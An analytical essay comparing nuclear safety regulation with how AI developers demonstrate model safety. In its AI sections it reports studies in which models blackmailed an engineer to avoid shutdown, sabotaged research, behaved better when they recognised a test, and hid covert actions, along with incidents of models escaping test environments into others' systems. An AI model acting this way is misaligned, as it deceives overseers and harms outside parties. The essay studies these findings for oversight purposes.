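Much of this argument depends on what a rule requires. *Prescriptive* regulation specifies what a company must have or do. For example, newly licensed plants must have five full-time safety engineers. An inspector can check compliance quickly by counting the engineers, but will learn little about how useful they are.

*Performance-based* regulation sets a measurable result and leaves the method to the company. Under the NRC's 1988 approach to a total loss of alternating current, a utility chooses a reliability target for starting and running its emergency diesel generators, usually 95 or 97.5 percent, and must maintain them well enough to meet it. MIT researchers later studied these generators using expert surveys and data from an operating plant, and concluded that many of the detailed requirements for them did not increase safety.

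The method needs events frequent enough to count. Even diesel generator tests provide little data. A generator that fails 1 time in 10 still has a 39 percent chance of failing no more than once in 20 tests, and so of appearing to meet a 95 percent reliability target. The method cannot work for core damage, because a regulator cannot wait for enough damaged cores to measure the rate.

*Goal-based* regulation sets a broad aim and requires the company to argue that it has met it. British law, for example, requires a reactor's operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. When the designers of the reactor for Hinkley Point C in England submitted their plans, British regulators asked for a convincing argument that its computerized control and protection systems were independent enough of each other. The designers did not convince them, so they added a simpler backup that does not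 use computers, although no rule had prescribed one.

### The safety case and the Nimrod

A safety case is a document that argues for a claim about a particular system in a particular use. It divides the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A safety case for the relief valve at TMI-2 might have claimed that a stuck valve would not uncover the core. It would have had to show that the valve rarely stuck, that operators would notice if it did, that one of them would shut the block valve, and that nobody would turn off the injection pumps in the meantime.

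A good reviewer could have challenged every step. If the reviewer had asked how operators would notice a problem, the author would have had to cite the indicator light, and asking what the light measured would have exposed the flaw. But a hurried author could have written "position indicated in control room", attached a wiring diagram, and moved on.

British experience suggests that authors are often hurried. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft first built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a compartment with no fire suppression system. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009 and described its lessons to the British nuclear industry eight years later.

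The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and was "riddled with errors", according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. It was finished in March 2005, eighteen months before the crash. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that it had failed to deal properly with 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one. The Ministry of Defence had given the whole job to the aircraft's manufacturer. Nobody at the base that flew and serviced the Nimrods took part, and few there knew that the document existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation.

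The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. They therefore treated writing the safety case as a formality. This combined two errors that were separate at Three Mile Island, because confidence in the aircraft's record made a poor demonstration of its safety seem sufficient.

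Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally and called the result "paper safety". Consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft wrote long documents in obscure language, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They analyzed old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear. Auditors checked the process used to produce a document, not whether its argument was right. The inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people in London, had heard similar criticisms of the railways' safety cases.

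He still considered safety cases invaluable and recommended keeping them. He wanted them to be shorter and written in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming safety. He endorsed a related suggestion from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety engineers at the University of York, that authors should argue that the risks are controlled, and identify where they are not, instead of arguing that the system is safe. The new name seems the least important of these proposals. Crews and mechanics knew how the aircraft behaved in service, so involving them would have given the authors information missing from their archives.

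Every kind of demonstration considered so far can succeed at an unsafe plant or aircraft:

| What the company shows | How it can mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A program that meets a written standard | The standard leaves out the hazard. | Operator training at TMI-2 |
| A good score on a chosen measure | The damage does not affect the measure. | Davis-Besse's green indicators before 2002 |
| A calculated risk below a limit | An optimistic assumption does the work. | The relief valve, if operators err 1 time in 200 |
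| An argument that the system is safe | The author assumes the conclusion. | The Nimrod safety case |

So the Commission's criticism also applies to goal-based regulation, though this approach has the advantage of putting the reasoning in writing, where a critic can find the weak step. Anyone who read the Nimrod's safety case closely could have found its unresolved hazards. But written reasoning helps only if the reader understands the system, has time to check, and can refuse approval without wrecking a career or a schedule. Unlike Hinkley Point C, the Nimrod had no such readers. A regulator with detailed rules and good engineers may do better than one that sets goals but has nobody able to challenge the answers.

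### What happened when plants followed the same rule differently

Marcus (1988), in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, came closest to testing the Commission's idea directly. He studied how plants responded to the requirement for five on-site safety engineers who were to report to someone outside the chain of command for producing power. His team compared the documents of 24 plants with the NRC's standard version, then held 80 interviews at 13 of the plants between February and September 1982.

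Marcus called a plant "rule-bound" if it did what the NRC expected and little more, and "autonomous" if it adapted requirements to its own circumstances or acted before it had to. Five plants were rule-bound and eight were autonomous. He then compared the events each plant had reported to the NRC.

| Average per plant | Rule-bound | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| All reported events, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
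| All reported events, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Significant events, 1982 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Capacity rating, 1982 | 59.1 percent | 61.7 percent |

The rule-bound plants had three times as many events due to human error. When Marcus controlled for the previous year's record, the plant's age, and its owner's size, debt and profits, the difference was still 20 to 25 events. For significant events, which mattered most, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

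His most telling comparison involved four plants that had set up almost identical groups of engineers and would all have passed a checklist inspection. Two had set up their groups because the NRC required it. At those plants, the engineers worked in a temporary building in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. A manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and held his thumb and forefinger a quarter of an inch apart to show how many the plant had acted on. The other two plants had created their groups voluntarily, and staff there said they carried out the engineers' recommendations promptly.

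Marcus concluded that plants with poor records follow rules mechanically and continue to perform poorly, while plants with good records keep their freedom and continue to perform well. The previous year's events correctly predicted a plant's approach in 11 of 13 cases. If he is right, tighter rules for poorly performing plants could make them worse.

The figures are much weaker evidence of cause than they look. The better plants were already better in 1981, before the new groups could have done much, and competent managers could account for both the good record and the thoughtful response. In a later NRC study, past performance was the most consistent predictor of future performance, which fits that explanation as well as it fits Marcus's. He could not check whether the gap in human errors had widened since 1981, because the NRC had changed its definition and there was no comparable count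 for that year. Some of the autonomous plants had only planned their new groups in 1982, so those groups are unlikely to have prevented many mistakes that year.

In Marcus's favor, total events rose by 18 percent at the rule-bound plants and fell by 8 percent at the autonomous ones, whereas chance alone would tend to bring unusually bad plants back toward the average. But the rule-bound plants were also newer, and one that started up during 1981 would report more events in 1982 simply because it ran all year. His fullest model used six variables to explain 13 plants, which is a lot of variables for so small a sample. Marcus acknowledged that his sample was small, that classifying the plants took judgment, and that event reports might be inaccurate.

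His results also give little support for abolishing rules. The autonomous plants chose within limits that the NRC had set, and at least some of them would probably not have created a safety group without the accident and pressure from the NRC.

Strict regulation does not have to crowd out thought. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast, it coexisted with an active search for hazards. La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, described the plant, where a team of social scientists spent more than 100 person-days over six months from the fall of 1989. The team had not planned to study regulation, but was surprised to find that the plant set itself higher standards than the NRC's and met them. A radiation protection manager told the team that he gave NRC inspectors a list of his four or five worst problems and invited them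 to check his solutions. La Porte and Thomas stressed that one plant cannot represent the industry.

### Violations that inspectors miss

If plants that break the rules tend to have more problems, the rules probably cover something that matters. Feinstein's *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989) examined violations using data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections. But inspectors record only the violations they notice. If a plant breaks rules at a rate λ and an inspector notices a fraction *p* of the violations, the recorded rate is λ*p*. Ten recorded violations could mean that ten occurred and the inspector noticed them all, or that forty occurred and the inspector noticed a quarter of them.

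Records from one inspector at one plant can't show whether a low violation count reflects good compliance or poor detection. But if two inspectors visit similar plants and one keeps finding twice as many violations, the inspectors probably account for the difference. Feinstein used this kind of variation in Poisson models and allowed for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next. He could then rank plants by their tendency to break rules, compare inspectors, and examine how undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences.

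His design is better than Marcus's for establishing who complied, because it uses far more data and does not assume that a plant with no recorded violations followed the rules. It has the same trouble establishing cause, since careless management could produce both the violations and the abnormal occurrences. In that case, enforcing the rules would reduce the violations without correcting the careless management. The numbers of undetected violations are also estimates, and they depend on which inspectors the NRC sends to which plants. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that less experienced inspectors go disproportionately to plants far from the NRC's regional offices. A low violation count at a remote plant may therefore reflect either compliance or an inexperienced inspector.

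Amore and colleagues estimated that doubling inspectors' experience raises plant staff's scores in emergency training by 0.3 percentage points. This is some evidence that the quality of enforcement matters, not just the text of the rules. But the effect is small, and it was measured in training scores, a kind of measure the Commission had come to distrust.

### The rewriting of the NRC's rules

The argument took on practical consequences on May 23, 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to revise its regulations. The order also called for a decision on any new reactor application within 18 months and directed the agency to reconsider its assumptions about the harm from low doses of radiation. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear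 power.

The NRC proposed the largest changes in the summer of 2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported on a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing in July. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of licensing and oversight for existing and new plants. The agency aimed to eliminate outdated requirements, allow more flexibility and pay more attention to risk (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*), much of which Pigford had asked for in 1979.

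In October 2026, the NRC finalized the first major change to reactor rules under the order. Applicants for commercial licenses can now draw on the Energy Department's or the Department of War's earlier approval of a demonstration reactor. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), they must still show that they meet the NRC's requirements and identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Real test data are better than calculations, so the rule could improve the evidence. It would do harm if reviewers began to treat another department's approval as proof that the NRC's requirements are met. A successful trial wouldn't prove a reactor safe either, since one that damaged its core once a year on average would have a 37 percent chance of getting through a one-year trial unharmed.

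On November 12 the NRC announced that it would narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, its panel of outside experts, to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The NRC used a direct final rule, a procedure for changes an agency expects to be uncontroversial. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that the reform focuses the committee's expertise "where it matters most".

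The Kemeny Commission had similarly recommended that the committee no longer have to review every license application. But it also wanted the committee to have more staff, the right to raise any safety issue in licensing hearings, and the power to initiate rulemaking. Narrowing the committee's duties without adding that staff or those powers carries out only the easier part of the recommendation. The hazard at Three Mile Island involved an ordinary valve on a reactor of a familiar type, so a committee that looked mainly at new technology could easily have missed it. The members could have taken it up as "safety-significant", but only if someone had already recognized its significance.

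Supporters of the rewrite argue that if the NRC spends less effort on requirements that do little for safety, it can spend more on those that do. The Commission and Pigford both gave them grounds for this argument. Critics fear a regulator with a stake in the industry's growth. When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned that it would compromise the NRC's independence and virtually guarantee a serious accident. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence, but the Commission raised the same underlying worry when it complained about a "promotional philosophy".

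The Commission's reasoning makes the deadlines harder to defend than the cuts. Anyone can check whether the NRC decided an application within 18 months, but hardly anyone can check how thoroughly its reviewers examined it. A reviewer who finds an unexplained problem in the seventeenth month has to choose between meeting the deadline and investigating the problem properly.

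## Whether AI safety demonstrations invite the same mistake

AI developers also have to persuade others that a complicated product is safe, and they release new versions every few months. The Commission's finding applies to them only if three things are true: they show safety largely by completing a checklist, they can complete it while the hazard remains, and people then mistake the completed checklist for safety. The evidence for the first two is good, but the third is as hard to establish for AI as it was for reactors.

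### What developers have to show

An AI model learns its behavior from text and other data, so its developer finds out what it will do mainly by testing it. The companies that make the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own rules for what to test and what to do if a model reaches a set level of danger.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. If a model reaches the "High" level in any of them, the company must have safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. An internal group reviews the evidence, and the company's leadership decides. Later that year, Sam Coggins and colleagues argued that the document guaranteed no particular precaution,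 partly because it allowed the chief executive to release a dangerous model anyway.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models and requires developers who sign it to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and sends a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, let alone of safety.

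California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law lists subjects the framework must cover but sets no limit on how dangerous a model can be.

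On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the newest of these arrangements, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page document calls for controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the day's terms for the industry as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing itself.

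| | Who decides what is too dangerous | What the company must produce | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company | Test results, safeguards and a decision by management | Varies | None, unless a law applies |
| EU code | The company, for at least four listed risks | A framework and a report on each model | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |
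| SB 53 | The company | A published framework, model reports and incident reports | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | The company | Controls, an internal team and a board committee | An auditor the company hires | None |

In December the six companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then, but no date applies to the auditors' findings.

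A company can meet all these dates with things an outsider can count: a team, a contract, some documents and a meeting. Two of the nuclear plants Marcus studied had the safety engineers the NRC required, but kept them in a temporary building in the parking lot. The accord demands more than its timetable does, since the auditor is supposed to judge whether the controls work.

The first premise is therefore mostly right, with the important difference that a utility complied with rules the NRC had written, whereas an AI developer largely complies with its own. People who know the model can then choose the tests, but so can people who want to release it. Besides working through lists, though, developers publish long reports on new models that include open-ended investigations, and the EU code calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior.

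### Passing a test while the hazard remains

Some of the best evidence for the second premise comes from a developer's experiments on its own models. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Anthropic's model, Claude, not to do such things. The researchers measured how often Claude blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

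Researchers first generated tens of thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it had behaved well. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also included reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with almost three times as much of this material, to about 1 percent.

These gains did not carry over to separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct. The researchers warned that this kind of training makes misconduct harder to detect without making it much rarer in general.

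Training on conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice worked better. The researchers needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text to get the same improvement on the test, and the model also did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered most. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

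The reactor operators' examination had the same weakness, because candidates could pass by memorizing answers they did not understand. Anthropic's researchers worried that Claude might likewise learn to recite its principles without acting on them. They found that models that recalled the principles better also did better on open-ended questions and the blackmail test, so the models had not learned the principles only by rote.

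AI developers have one advantage over the NRC because they can hold back a second examination that nobody has trained for, whereas a reactor operator's only other test might be a real accident. The advantage shrinks if developers also train on the second examination, or keep choosing whichever training method produces the best scores on it.

The experiments used older models from one company, but the problem also appeared in a product. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had trained on cases like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

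### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave better because it detects that someone is testing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use, with 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group.

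A model can behave differently when it recognizes a test, as Bronson Schoen and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that the awareness explained part of the improvement.

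Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the situations it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, the measured rate of misconduct is 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent. If a new version recognizes 98 percent of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.2 percent. The developer would record a tenfold improvement even though the new version misbehaves just as often in real use.

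Even a test that no model can recognize may miss rare failures. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 situations has a 97 percent chance of passing 300 tests in a row. In a million real situations of the same kind, it would misbehave about 100 times.

### Whether people take the tests for safety

The Commission inferred the industry's beliefs from its conduct and from sworn testimony. No comparable inquiry has examined an AI developer. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that AI developers are predisposed to drift toward failure, even if they complete every safety process. They apply Vaughan's idea that people come to accept warning signs when nothing bad follows. In the *Challenger* disaster, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they find four causes of such drift: pressure to produce,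 false assurance from past success, information that does not reach the right people, and the weakening of independent oversight. They see all four at AI developers.

Their account of Three Mile Island only partly matches the Commission's. They describe years of minor anomalies that staff handled with improvised workarounds, which became standard practice, but TMI-2 had been licensed for only 13 months. The hot tailpipe and the constantly lit alarms fit their description, but the Commission put more weight on poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and unheeded warnings from other plants.

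Barkett and colleagues also write that safety information never reached people with the authority and knowledge to act on it. The Commission found that it did reach such people at Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but that they failed to get it to the operators. An AI company that accepted Barkett and colleagues' account would make sure that researchers' warnings reached its executives. If the Commission's account is the better guide, the company would also need to check that the executives made a decision and that it reached the staff running the model.

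The operators' training would have been a better example for their argument than the workarounds, because the training met the NRC's standard and still failed. They expect the same kind of failure from AI developers.

For AI, they cite safety researchers who resigned in protest, revisions to the companies' frameworks, and models that pass standard tests but behave worryingly in other settings. They acknowledge that companies learning under difficult conditions might produce the same record, and that "consistency is not proof". They suggest that revisions prompted by new safety findings would indicate learning, while revisions that follow competitors' moves would indicate drift.

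That distinction may be hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It gave reasons of both kinds, saying that competitors had made no such promise and that tests had been less conclusive than it had hoped.

OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-6.1 Astra model is evidence that such tests can affect release decisions despite commercial pressure. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28, 2026 that the company had shelved the model's planned October release. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model showed increased deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

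But someone who equated passing tests with safety would also hold back a model that failed them. It would count against the third premise if a company kept looking for problems after a model had passed. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's blackmail rate was near zero, but the researchers treated this as a narrow success, looked for misconduct elsewhere and changed how they trained later models. When Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same kind of test, they wrote that this did not guarantee its safety in all situations.

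This is evidence of conduct, which Pigford thought more reliable than guesses about attitudes. But it is also a company's account of its own work, and the researchers who understand a test's limits may not decide whether to release a model.

Outsiders may be more likely to make the mistake. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers could read a favorable report on a few controls as an endorsement of the whole system. The third premise is therefore plausible for customers, boards and officials who see only the result, but nobody has shown that it holds for developers.

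### Where the comparison with reactors fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is harder to detect, and poses risks that experts disagree about. Many of these objections concern nuclear weapons, not power plants. Hatz argues that comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because a difference may explain why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

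The Commission's complaint about voluminous rules does not apply to the White House accord, which is two pages long. The NRC's July 2026 proposal to rewrite reactor licensing was 553 pages. AI developers can hardly claim that the accord leaves them no time to look for hazards, but a short list can still mislead because it leaves more out.

Reactor rules also had a firmer basis in engineering than AI standards do. Engineers could calculate the pressure that a containment building had to withstand, and the one at TMI-2 held. Nobody can yet inspect an AI model's internals and reliably calculate how it will behave in a new situation. Meeting an AI standard is therefore usually weaker evidence of safety than meeting a good structural standard. But developers who know their tests are provisional have less excuse for trusting them too much.

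An AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a relief valve sticks just as often whether or not an inspector is watching. In this respect the model is more like the operators, who could cheat or memorize answers. A regulator that tested models only as equipment would miss any such change in behavior.

A developer also runs many copies of the same model, all with the same faults. Using one copy to check another may add little protection, just as having two emergency feedwater lines did not help TMI-2 while both were closed. But copies make evidence faster to collect. Babcock & Wilcox's reactors took years to produce nine stuck relief valves, whereas a developer can run a test thousands of times in a day and then correct every copy it controls.

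### Human oversight

Developers often answer doubts about a model by promising that a person will check its work. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC assumed that operators could help in an accident but not make it worse. Developers who promise human oversight repeat that assumption if nobody measures how well the person checks the model's work.

Several recent experiments suggest that people often do it badly. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose. All had been trained in using AI and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. They scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who saw only correct advice. The training evidently did not protect them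 from bad advice, although a trial this small gives only a rough estimate of the effect.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave found a similar pattern in experiments with 1,372 people, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Access to an AI assistant raised participants' accuracy on reasoning problems by about 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by about 15 points when the assistant was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced the effect but did not remove it.

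Relying on AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI use may explain part of the decline.

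Software engineers supervise AI agents, which can act on a computer as well as give advice. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding tool let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is sensible if they notice it in time.

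The operator calculation applies here too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI makes a harmful decision once in 100 cases. A reviewer catches one in five of these but also wrongly overrules one in 100 good decisions, with equally harmful results. The rate of harm is

0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.018,

which is nearly twice the rate without a reviewer.

In many uses, though, a reviewer can only block actions, and blocking a harmless one only causes delay, so the reviewer can do little direct harm. The block valve at TMI-2, which the NRC counted on an operator to shut, is then a closer parallel than the injection pumps. A company can make the same error by weakening an automatic safeguard because a person will be watching.

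The EU's AI Act avoids the simplest version of the old assumption. It requires developers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. But reviewers who are aware of this tendency can still miss errors. Instead of taking this safeguard on trust, a company could measure it by inserting known errors into the reviewers' work and recording how many they catch, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage scans.

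### Safety cases for AI

Researchers have proposed that AI developers write safety cases too. The easiest argument is that the model is not capable of serious harm. As models improve, developers have to argue instead that outside controls would contain a harmful model, or that the model can be trusted. Trustworthiness is hardest to test if the model can recognize the tests.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes checking these arguments against experience. A developer would have to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their precautions.

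Requiring companies to put their safety claims in writing and report evidence against them would address what the Commission called a lack of closure. If Babcock & Wilcox had claimed in writing that operators would leave high-pressure injection running during a leak, the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse would have contradicted the claim, even though it harmed nobody. The company would have had to report the incident, and the regulator could have told every plant with a similar reactor what to change.

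The scheme would still miss a hazard that nobody considered when writing the case, because an event can only weaken claims the case makes. Ortega also limits the proposal to models already released to the public, but several of the 2026 incidents happened earlier, during testing. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents too. Rules that start at release would not cover such incidents, so the case would also have to be written before dangerous tests.

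The Nimrod's safety case shows that people can complete such a document without thinking through the hazards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this. It blames the 2011 Fukushima disaster partly on officials who followed formal procedures but overlooked uncomfortable facts, and argues that AI developers should document how they actively engage with hazards, not just that they comply. Among other things, it proposes detailed templates for showing that an organization is learning, but a company could fill these in as mechanically as any other form. A list of hazards that staff had found, with the date the company fixed each one, would be harder to fake.

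### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators are more useful if they can investigate for themselves. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared the six to examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

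OpenAI announced similar agreements the next month in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work at OpenAI within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Good access would have helped at Davis-Besse, where auditors praised the cleaning of the reactor lid without looking at it. But the NRC's resident inspector there learned of the deposits and did not tell his supervisor, so an evaluator also needs time, curiosity and someone who will act on a warning. The NRC could order a plant to shut down, whereas under these agreements the evaluators' main power over a company that ignores them is to publish their findings.

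Limits on what evaluators can publish therefore matter more than they would for a regulator. If a developer replaces its models every few months, a long delay could make a report obsolete before anyone reads it. Developers can reasonably redact trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but readers cannot tell whether a deleted passage contained an unwelcome finding. Developers could reduce this doubt by letting evaluators say publicly when they disagree with a redaction.

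The White House accord is vaguer about its auditors. Desai points out that the signatories did not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could review controls it helped design. The objection is sound, although Desai's firm sells such audits and might gain from stricter qualifications. The companies could address the problem by publishing each auditor's scope, methods and business ties.

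### An industry body backed by insurers

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could grow into something like INPO. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, the risk that all the companies would lose public trust together, and the constant threat of government action.

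Like nuclear utilities, AI developers would all be damaged by a disaster at one of them. But they have less reason to share what they know. Most utilities in INPO's early years had regional monopolies and lost little by sharing, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works. Rees thought INPO's influence had depended on the NRC, but the threat of regulation is uncertain for AI developers. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

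Insurance could supply some of the missing pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that the law require the main developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up an insurer just for itself. Because the mutual would pay for disasters, it would have a reason to inspect its members, fund safety research and refuse cover to careless ones. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund this paper's research.

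The insurer would have very little data for setting its prices. Suppose the leading developers have a combined 20 company-years of experience without a catastrophe. There would be a 5 percent chance of that record even if the true rate were 15 percent per company-year, but the true rate could also be close to zero. The expected annual loss on $10 billion of cover could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to $1.5 billion per company.

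The mutual would have to rely on its inspectors' judgment instead. Trout notes that critics have caught insurers encouraging box-checking and even helping customers hide information. The nuclear mutual had an advantage because it insured its members' own reactors, and an owner can't easily ignore the loss of a plant. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the mutual, so an AI mutual would have reason to check more than the paperwork only if the law made its members pay for the harm.
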